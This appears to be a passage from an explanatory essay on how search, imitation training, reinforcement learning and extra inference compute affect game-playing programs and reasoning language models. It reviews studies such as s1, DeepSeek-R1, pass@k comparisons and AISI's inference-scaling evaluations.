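Q + c·p·√n / (m + 1),

where p is the probability that the imitator gives the move and the other symbols mean the same as in the earlier rule for tree search. A very large c makes the program play almost exactly like the original imitator. As c approaches zero, it plays whatever looks strongest. Values in between improve the play while penalizing large departures from the imitator's habits.

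The table shows how often the most likely move matched the one a person played. The search used only 50 trial continuations per move.

| Players predicted | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
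| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search made the programs' play slightly more human-like, with the largest effect when they imitated the strongest chess players, who presumably plan the most. Search also made the programs much stronger. With some settings, they won more than 90% of games against the same network without search and still predicted human moves better than it did. Their play became less human-like only when the search had too much freedom.

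That win rate may overstate the benefit of search, because the network without search played at a temperature of 1 and so made stray blunders that a lower temperature would have removed without extra compute. Jacob and colleagues also did not test the programs against people. They conclude only that search should bring an imitator closer to the strength of the 1900-rated players it imitates, not that it would beat them.

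The tradeoff was sharper in a version of Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, in which players cannot communicate. Ordinary search played well but predicted human moves poorly. A search penalized for departing from the human imitator matched the imitator's accuracy at predicting human moves and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of it. With a smaller penalty, the search played slightly better than ordinary search and was still more human-like. Staying fairly close to human play did not weaken the search here, perhaps because success in Diplomacy depends on guessing what the other players will do.

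More search does not necessarily make up for a weaker network. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network to predict expert moves from human games and compared it with AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. Both players had the same network design and searched for about 0.4 seconds per move. The human-trained player was better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

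The self-taught player took 36 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, so the imitator with search was probably weaker than AlphaGo Lee. It is unclear whether the imitator was stronger than the people it had learned from, because Silver and colleagues compared it only with other programs.

None of these game-playing programs is quite a pure imitator. To search, a program must estimate how good a position is, and these networks learned to do that partly from records of who won. Text rarely comes with such a clear result.

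### Making a model keep thinking

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tried something closer to pure imitation in a language model. They collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models write out its reasoning and answer for each. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, on 1,000 of these examples, chosen for difficulty and variety. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The new model, s1-32B, solved 50% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 26.7% for the original.

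An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, so s1-32B probably learned a way of working more than particular answers. The researchers suspect that pretraining on a very large amount of text had already given the model the ability, and that the 1,000 examples only activated it. The choice of examples still mattered, because training on a random 1,000 from the same collection gave a score of only 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, hardly more than the selected set.

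A method called budget forcing controls how long the model thinks. If the model goes on for too long, the program inserts the marker that ends its reasoning, and the model has to answer. If the model tries to stop too early, the program removes that marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to answer. After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, recounts and finds three.

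The AI researcher Yann LeCun gave a good reason to expect this to fail. According to a comment on Yudkowsky's post, he has argued that a model continuing its own text drifts away from the human text it learned from. It treats an early mistake as true and builds on it, so long outputs should get steadily worse. Another commenter replied that people also make mistakes as they think, then notice and fix them. In the raspberry example, a model did this, but only after a program interrupted it.

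Adding "Wait" up to six times raised s1-32B's score on the full AIME from 50% to 56.7%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. Adding it twice gained one problem, while adding "Hmm" or "Alternatively" twice gained none. The improvement had leveled off by the sixth time, and the researchers warn that forcing the model to continue too often can trap it in repetitive loops. With the extra thinking, s1-32B came within one problem of its Gemini teacher, which solved 18 (60%). A later version, s1.1, learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning instead, as Hariri and colleagues describe.

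Gemini's reasoning may be due in large part to reinforcement learning. If so, s1-32B gained some of the benefit by imitating it. The experiment shows that brief imitation training can pass long reasoning from one model to another, but it can't show whether a model could have learned it from human examples alone.

Later work found the extra thinking less effective than the first results suggested. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that most, if not all, of the upward trend in such experiments comes from cutting the model's reasoning short. A model that has to answer halfway through a calculation does badly, so its score rises as the limit is relaxed, but only to the level it would reach without a limit. Adding "Wait" to make the model reason for longer gave inconsistent results. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive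 Tasks Yet* (2025), which includes tests of newer models with up to 12 added "Wait"s, concludes that longer reasoning is not yet effective for questions that depend on knowing facts.

Zitong Yang, who started the s1 project with Niklas Muennighoff, writes in his doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), that the abilities of language models remain "fundamentally capped by their human creators", partly because training depends on a finite supply of human text. One remedy he explores is to have models search for better training algorithms and test them, so that experimental results, and not just human examples, determine which ideas are kept.

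## What does reinforcement learning add to imitated reasoning?

Developers train today's strongest reasoning models with reinforcement learning as well as on human writing. If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it had already learned from that writing, these models are fairly good evidence of what imitation and thinking time can achieve together. If it teaches new ways to reason, a system that only imitates people might gain much less from thinking longer than these models do.

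### How R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero, the DeepSeek model that got no worked examples after pretraining, learned from its own attempts. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program gave each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. (A second reward, for keeping to the required format, doesn't matter here.) The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then gave each answer a score,

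A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Training made answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

If four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, it scores about 3.9, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. But if all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 has only a 1.6% chance of including a correct answer.

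R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in this way, and DeepSeek estimates that renting the chips cost $202,000. A revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives R1-Zero's final score on the 2024 AIME as 77.9%, higher than the 71.0% in early reports. The model's accuracy on the hardest of the five levels of MATH problems rose from about 55% to 90%.

Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common during training, which DeepSeek takes as a sign that the model developed reflection by itself. But the use of "wait" surged only after step 8,000, and DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, which may explain part of the surge. DeepSeek also says that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in that text also contained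 answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have passed on some of those models' knowledge.

DeepSeek alternated imitation and reinforcement learning to train R1, the more readable model. People and another model first rewrote R1-Zero's correct answers as conversational examples. A version trained on these examples solved 59.0% of the AIME problems, and reinforcement learning raised its score to 74.0%. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct solutions from the 74.0% version. The resulting model scored 78.1%, and a last round of reinforcement learning raised this to 79.8%. A model could therefore learn nearly all of the skill by imitation, but the solutions it imitated came from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

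### Do base models already have the ability?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward training lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They gave both models many attempts at each problem and compared pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If reward training had taught new methods, the trained model should have stayed ahead no matter how many attempts each got.

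The mathematics tests used Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. These tests covered six benchmarks, from grade-school word problems to the AIME, with up to 128 attempts per problem on some and 1,024 on others. Further tests on programming and problems with images used starting models that had already had some fine-tuning.

The reward-trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of science and mathematics questions called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, including all 19 that its reward-trained version solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, another trained model failed to solve four that its starting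 model could solve, and solved one that its starting model could not.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the grade-school set, the base model got 25 problems right at least once but less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them at least one chain of thought was sound. For the AIME, they removed problems that were easy to guess and found a sound chain for five of the six problems they could judge.

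They also followed Qwen2.5-7B through training on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

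After training, the model was almost three times as likely to solve a new problem in one attempt, but the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points. The reduced variety of its answers caused only part of this drop. When the researchers raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts.

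The paper's claim that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones is somewhat too strong. In its comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on 500 MATH problems at 256 attempts, by at most 1.2 points. A more careful reading is that reward training greatly improved the first attempt and hardly changed the set of problems the models could solve, except that longer training shrank it.

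There is less evidence for the further claim that all the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model. The researchers looked at only two AIME problems. They took 16 of the trained model's answers to each and found that the base model gave those answers fairly high probabilities.

Yue and colleagues suggest that language allows too many possible answers for a model to explore. In Go, a program that starts from random play can find strategies no person has taught it. A language model can write vastly more answers than there are ways to play a game of Go, and nearly all of them are nonsense that earns no reward. Pretraining makes learning possible by steering the model toward sensible answers, but it also keeps the model close to the text it was trained on.

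### Training for longer

One reply is that these models had too little reward training. In ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), Nvidia researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer. They took steps to keep it exploring, such as regularly updating the reference model it had to stay close to. They reported that this expanded what the model could solve.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, checked this question by question. Four of them had worked on ProRL. They gave ProRL and its starting model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each of 3,404 questions. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics. It also failed on 175 questions that the starting model solved.

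The effect varied a lot between tasks. On a hard puzzle about coloring networks, ProRL was right on its first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model scored 40% and ProRL 30%. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts the researchers sampled. Other reward-trained models with 7 or 14 billion parameters also lost more questions than they gained, though the numbers were smaller. One 14-billion-parameter model gained eight and lost 23.

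Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 1,024 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of missing it in any batch of 1,024, so even two runs of the same model would differ. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't easily explain 48 gains and 175 losses. ProRL therefore seems to have learned to solve a few questions its starting model practically couldn't, while losing the ability to solve a larger number.

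DeepSeek had already trained ProRL's starting model to imitate the reasoning of R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore measures what more reinforcement learning adds to such a model, rather than to an ordinary base model.

In another test by Wu and colleagues, imitation expanded the range of problems a model could solve more than reinforcement learning did. They trained two copies of a base model on the same mathematics problems, one by imitation (supervised fine-tuning) and one by reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem on the Minerva benchmark, the reinforcement-learning copy scored 40.8% and the fine-tuned copy 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned copy scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the reinforcement-learning copy 55.2%. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on R1's reasoning outperformed its base model at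 every number of attempts they tested.

### Lucky answers and sound reasoning

Another reply is that pass@k overstates the base model's reasoning ability. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of a model's answers are correct. With τ at 20%, for example, one lucky answer in 1,024 attempts doesn't count as solving the problem. Popular training methods rank differently under this measure.

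*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a reward-trained version of it on five mathematics benchmarks. They argue that flawed solutions with correct answers inflate scores based on answers alone, and that reward training does encourage sound reasoning. However, they relied on a model with only eight billion parameters to judge the reasoning. It checked each chain several times, but it could still make the same mistake every time.

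These objections weaken the mathematics results more than the programming ones, because a program that passes a full set of tests is almost never a lucky guess. The starting models caught up with the trained ones in programming too. Yue and colleagues also found sound reasoning behind most of the rare successes they read, although they checked only a few dozen problems.

### When reliability becomes a new ability

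In a strict sense, no training can take a model beyond its base model, because a base model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny. Whether a base model "can" solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets, so it is hard to distinguish a more capable model from a more reliable one.

Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve it 21% of the time, even though it has learned no new kind of step. The model could also have learned to be this reliable from much shorter problems, since the base model would solve a four-step problem about once in 16 attempts.

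*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a similar view. It argues that reward training makes the model better at simple sub-tasks it can already solve, and that the model can then combine them into longer lines of reasoning that were absent before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses a problem with R1-Zero's training method, which is that the model learns nothing from a question when all its answers are wrong. This affects the questions that most require new reasoning. The paper argues that a curriculum of gradually harder problems can get around this. Like Yue and colleagues, it tests whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model never solved, given the same large number of attempts.

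Neither paper shows that ordinary reward training expands what a model can do on most benchmarks. Yue and colleagues present their result as a limit of current methods and don't claim that such training could never do so. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often training includes plenty of solvable sub-tasks and problems at the edge of the model's ability, which make expansion more likely. Long problems should benefit the most, but the disputed experiments mainly use short ones. Some of their benchmarks also leave little room for improvement. For example, a base model that already solves 96% of the MATH problems in 256 attempts can gain at most four percentage points.

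### What this means for imitation plus thinking time

A correct answer among a thousand attempts is useful only if something can pick it out. On the MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% within 256 attempts but only 34.5% with one. Reward training raised the one-attempt score to about 75% by checking attempts against an answer key, which a person facing a new problem doesn't have. In effect, it moves the search from answering to training and stores some of what the checking found in the model's weights.

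With a good checker and a lot of inference compute, a model trained only by imitation could therefore match much of what small reward-trained models do on short problems with checkable answers, but it would do far worse without the checker.

The base model's limits are also not necessarily human limits. A base model can combine facts or steps that no single author put together, as the experiments with fictional experts showed. If it occasionally produces such combinations and a checker rewards them, training can make them routine. The trained model could then outperform every demonstrator, even if reward training added nothing to what the base model could already do.

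It is unclear how far this applies to the strongest models. Most of the evidence comes from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and a modest amount of reward training. In a talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern in a preliminary test of Magistral-Medium, which they described as near the frontier at the time. But they limited their summary to reinforcement learning in the open-source community, which they said may not yet have had its "AlphaGo moment". They suggested it might get there with more varied training problems, more computation, better exploration and tool use. The leading laboratories have worked on all of these, and outsiders can't run the same test on their models because the base models are not public.

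### Does the reasoning stay human-like?

A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether a model's working is readable. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that such a reward also doesn't ensure that the written reasoning produces the answer. DeepSeek applied a small penalty to R1-Zero for moving away from a reference model, but replaced that reference with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, so the model could still drift a long way during training.

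R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning rather than inventing a language of its own. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's training data, which was mostly Chinese and English. A bilingual person's notes might look similar. DeepSeek also found some later output chaotic, so it removed reasoning chains with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code from R1's training examples.

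DeepSeek tested whether the mixing helped by running reinforcement learning twice on a model with seven billion parameters, once with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. The model increasingly mixed languages during training without that reward. When the reward was added, the mixing stayed under control, mathematics scores were about the same, and programming scores fell slightly. So the mixed passages did little that a single language couldn't do, at least in a small model. But the extra reward only counts words, so it would not penalize a model that wrote in English but used the words in strange ways.

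Results for the full-sized models are more mixed. R1-Zero beat the more readable R1 on GPQA Diamond, by 75.8% to 71.5%, and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, by 88.1% to 78.8%. R1 was slightly better on the AIME and much better in programming contests. R1 was also trained on writing, general questions and harmlessness, so its readable style may not explain its lower scores. DeepSeek speculates that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "current human priors", but gives no example of a method that people didn't already know.

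In a small test by Yue and colleagues, the trained model's answers were among those the base model was most likely to write, so a fairly short course of reward training had left its reasoning close to the text the base model had learned to imitate. ProRL's longer training changed the probabilities more. On problems that the starting model could solve but the ProRL model no longer could, the ProRL model gave lower probabilities than the starting model to solutions written by R1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Because other models wrote these solutions, the result doesn't show that the ProRL model had become less human-like.

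The readability of a model's reasoning can also depend partly on presentation. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided the first person. R1 writes "I" more often because DeepSeek thought users would find that more engaging and chose training examples in that style. DeepSeek warns that the lively style reflects the company's design choices and does not mean the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

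## How much does each increase in thinking buy?

Charts of inference-time compute usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same amount, often ten. A straight line on such a chart means that

score = a + b·log₁₀(C),

where C is the compute spent per problem, a is the score at one unit of compute and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. Suppose b is 10 and a model scores 50% after thinking for one minute. It will need 10 minutes to score 60%, 100 minutes to score 70% and nearly 17 hours to score 80%. The first ten points cost nine extra minutes and the last ten cost 15 extra hours.

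The line can't stay straight forever, because no score can exceed 100%. Over a wide enough range, the curve looks like a stretched S. It is flat while nearly all the problems are too hard, steep in the middle and flat again near the top.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart of this kind. In *How well does RL scale*, the philosopher Toby Ord reads it as showing that 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score on the AIME from roughly 20% to 80%. That is about 30 points per tenfold increase, or nine points per doubling. Ord found almost the same slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on another AIME test. He found a similar slope for many OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of ARC Prize's abstract puzzles. In some cases, he notes, a model levels off below 80% or improves more slowly.

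### The brute-force objection

Ord had already warned, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), that people were misreading these charts. A straight line means exponential progress when the vertical axis is logarithmic, but here the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means that steady progress takes exponentially more compute. Ord calls this pattern a signature of brute force, because it often appears when someone tries the simplest approach to a problem over and over.

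Ord compared o1's curve with the repeated-sampling experiments by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, in which models made up to 10,000 attempts. Those results also formed nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80%, so the shape of o1's curve was no evidence that a long chain of thought worked better than many independent attempts. He guessed that it did, but OpenAI had left the numbers off its compute axis, so nobody outside the company could tell by how much.

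OpenAI's best o1 settings scored about 32% on ARC-AGI-1, while o3 scored 76% at a low setting and 88% at a high one. But o3's low setting used more than ten times as much compute as o1's low setting, and its high setting used more than 1,000 times as much. The high setting cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3. OpenAI had not tested the two models at the same cost, and it had tuned o3 for this benchmark, so these results don't show how much better o3 was at using a given amount of compute.

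Ord suggested looking at the whole curve. An improvement that only makes every answer cheaper by some factor shifts the curve left. He would be more impressed by a steeper curve or one that levels off at a higher score. His example is alpha-beta pruning, a method that lets a chess program skip moves that can't affect its choice. The work needed to look further ahead still grows exponentially, but the exponent is half as large, so at best the program can look twice as far ahead with the same work.

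Costs have fallen much faster than Ord expected. He assumed the price of a given result would fall about fourfold each year, so a thousandfold drop would take five years. In 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per task, less than a five-thousandth of what o3's high setting had cost. Some of that drop is probably specific to the benchmark, since developers had plenty of time to prepare for this kind of puzzle. Ord was right that o3's high score gave a misleading picture of what was affordable at the time, but scores that high became affordable within two years rather than five.

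### Trading training for thinking

A developer can use compute to train a better model or to let an existing one think for longer. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between the two in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks through self-play, with a search of 64 positions for each move. He then tested some of them with searches of 1 to 512 positions.

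On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much search, so ten times as much search replaced about seven times as much training. Jones had expected thinking at test time to take much less compute than training. He explains the result by saying that a search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions in every position that might come up.

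Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of their games. The odds would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. He says this may be a coincidence. His best networks matched a program that plays the nine-by-nine game perfectly. So more compute can lead to perfect play even when its returns look like those of brute force, at least in a game where a program can simulate every move and always determine who won.

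Noam Brown has described much larger gains from thinking time in his earlier work on poker. He said that letting a program think for about 20 seconds per hand helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker also has exact rules, so the program could work out the consequences of its choices, whereas a language model answering a question about medicine or history has nothing comparable to simulate.

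For language models, Ord suggests a rule of thumb in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

By this rule, an order of magnitude (ten times) more thinking is worth about five times as much pretraining, and 100 times more is worth about 25 times as much. The 0.7 comes from a range of 0.5 to 1 in earlier work, including Jones's, so the fivefold figure could be anything from three to ten. Ord warned that many methods available in early 2025 stopped helping at some point, after which no amount of extra inference compute would make up for less training.

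Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that moving from ordinary models to reasoning models gave roughly the same improvement as a tenfold increase in training compute on the benchmarks it examined. The plausible range for that multiple is 1 (no gain) to 100. These estimates are too rough to predict how a particular model will respond to more thinking, and they come from models that are now old.

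### Budgets of millions of tokens

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the returns for much newer models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of the team works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with far larger compute budgets than evaluators normally allow. Three of the models were from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three were from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4).

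Each model did ten runs of every task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, or its score. In the other half, it received only an acknowledgement. When the record of a run exceeded 130,000 tokens, the program replaced the older part with a summary written by the model, so the run could continue past the limit on how much text the model can read at once. A run ended early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

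The table compares scores at the largest budget that evaluators typically use with scores at the study's own limit. The last column shows how much a tenfold increase in budget would add to the score if the gain were spread evenly over the logarithm of the budget increase.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
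| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

How much a larger budget helps depends heavily on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that scores on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between one million and ten million tokens, but the usual budgets already cover most of that range. TerminalBench's gain is small mostly because its budget increased only slightly, and all six models were still improving at ten million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, more than 600 times the usual budget added almost nothing.

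The averages combine models with very different results, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. The token counts also include everything a model reads, and a model working with tools rereads much of its record at each step. A model with a budget of ten million tokens therefore produces much less than ten million tokens of new reasoning.

Part of the gain comes from telling models whether their answers are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Even the second figure reflects lenient scoring, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

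McFadyen and colleagues also ran a better test of the brute-force objection than the shape of a curve. They compared one long run that used a benchmark's full budget with ten short runs that each got a tenth of it. They counted the ten short runs as a success if any one of them succeeded, as if a perfect checker had picked the answer.

Averaged over the models, ten short runs still did much better than one long run on Humanity's Last Exam (60.6% against 41.7%). They were barely ahead on FrontierMath (65.3% against 62.5%), where the three newest models in the comparison, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did better with one long run. Opus 4.6 also did better with one long run on TerminalBench. If long runs were only a way of making more attempts, they should not beat separate attempts with a perfect checker. The models therefore seem to build on their earlier work on at least some long tasks,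 although 12 mathematics problems are a small sample.

Newer models also reached harder tasks on all five benchmarks and on a separate set of cybersecurity tasks. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it, so a single lucky success didn't count. Newer models usually solved the tasks within their reach more reliably, and they needed fewer tokens per solution on four of the six sets, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. So their advantage on the hardest mathematics seems to come from solving problems that older models couldn't solve within the budgets tested, rather than from using fewer tokens.

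### Thinking longer or doing longer work

AISI's cybersecurity tests allow even larger budgets. In most of them, a model has to break into a practice computer system and find hidden text. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from ten million tokens to 50 million. An average run with the 50-million limit cost about $10, a small fraction of what it had cost to run o3 on one abstract puzzle.

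The returns look better when AISI measures the length of the tasks that models can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the best models' time horizon on the cyber tasks was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, so using 20 times as many tokens made the horizon about seven times as long.

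METR (2026), a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, distinguishes two patterns. When a score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of spending, the useful number is the gain per doubling or per tenfold increase. When the returns follow a power law, the useful number is the elasticity, which is the change in the logarithm of the result divided by the change in the logarithm of spending. AISI's horizon figures give an elasticity of about 0.65, so doubling the budget increases the length of the tasks a model can complete by a little more than half.

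The same improvement can produce both patterns. A benchmark might have equal numbers of tasks that take people one to two hours, two to four hours, four to eight hours and so on. Each time a model's horizon doubles, the model solves one more group and its score rises by the same number of points. A power law in task length then appears as a straight line on the chart that Ord criticized. How disappointing the line looks therefore depends partly on which tasks the benchmark's designers chose.

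But much of the extra compute may simply go into doing more work. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model needed to solve the task with the time the task takes a person. Tokens rose roughly in proportion to time. AISI's rough figures are thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures are only a loose guide, because they rise faster than the power law AISI fitted. Its exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 implies that an hour-long task needs at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

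Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why models now use more compute. They may be doing tasks that would also take a person longer, or they may be spending more on a task relative to what it would cost to have a person do it. Only the second suggests that a model is making up for weaker ability with extra thinking. The Last Ones, an AISI test that simulates an attack on a computer network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, perhaps because 20 hours of work takes many steps however well the model thinks.

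Small puzzles allow a cleaner measurement, because researchers can change a problem's size and nothing else. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, did this with models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, on four kinds of arithmetic and algorithmic problems. Success rates fell roughly exponentially with problem size. For example, a model that solved half of the problems at one size would solve about a quarter at twice that size and an eighth at three times that size. Larger models could solve larger problems, with diminishing returns, but they were no better at limiting how fast their answers lengthened as the problems grew.

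The budget also affects how fast AI seems to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. METR similarly suggests that new models tend to make the most difference at high spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. If so, a fixed exchange rate such as Ord's 0.7 becomes less useful over time, because no amount of thinking would make an older model match a newer one.

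### Beyond the amounts used in training

A model learns to use thinking time during reinforcement learning, within certain compute limits. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, asks what happens when the model gets more compute than it had in training. A model trained with chains of up to 100,000 tokens might stop improving at that length, or it might still be improving at a million. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation.

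So that one unusually long training task doesn't change the threshold, Tillman defines N as the amount of compute per task such that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used N or less. A method shows compute extrapolation if performance keeps rising when the model uses more than N on a task.

Tillman describes the extrapolation with two numbers:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If a model improves until it uses 20 times N and then levels off, its ceiling is 20.
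- The slope compares the gains beyond N with the gains that the earlier trend would predict. If f is a curve fitted to performance up to N, the slope at a larger amount C is the number p for which f(N) + p·[f(C) − f(N)] equals the actual performance.

Suppose a model has gained ten points with each tenfold increase in thinking and scores 60% at N. If the trend continues, it will score 70% at ten times N. If it scores 65%, it has made half the predicted gain, so its slope is 0.5. If it still scores 60%, its slope is zero.

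Jones's Hex networks did this to a modest extent, as searches up to eight times as large as those used in training could still improve their play. Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 could not do the same with their chains of thought. He thinks developers began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some domains. He expects the limits to be highest in fields like mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can easily check whether it is making progress.

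AISI's tests fit that timing. Until recently, a larger budget rarely improved results in cybersecurity, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, new models have made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. On FrontierMath, too, the two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' study leveled off earlier than most of the newer ones.

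None of this proves that the models went beyond their training, because outsiders don't know how much compute the developers spent on each training task. The newer models may have trained on longer tasks. This matters for a system that imitates people. If it can extrapolate, it could learn from examples of a few hours' thought and then think productively for weeks. Otherwise, it would need examples that are weeks long.

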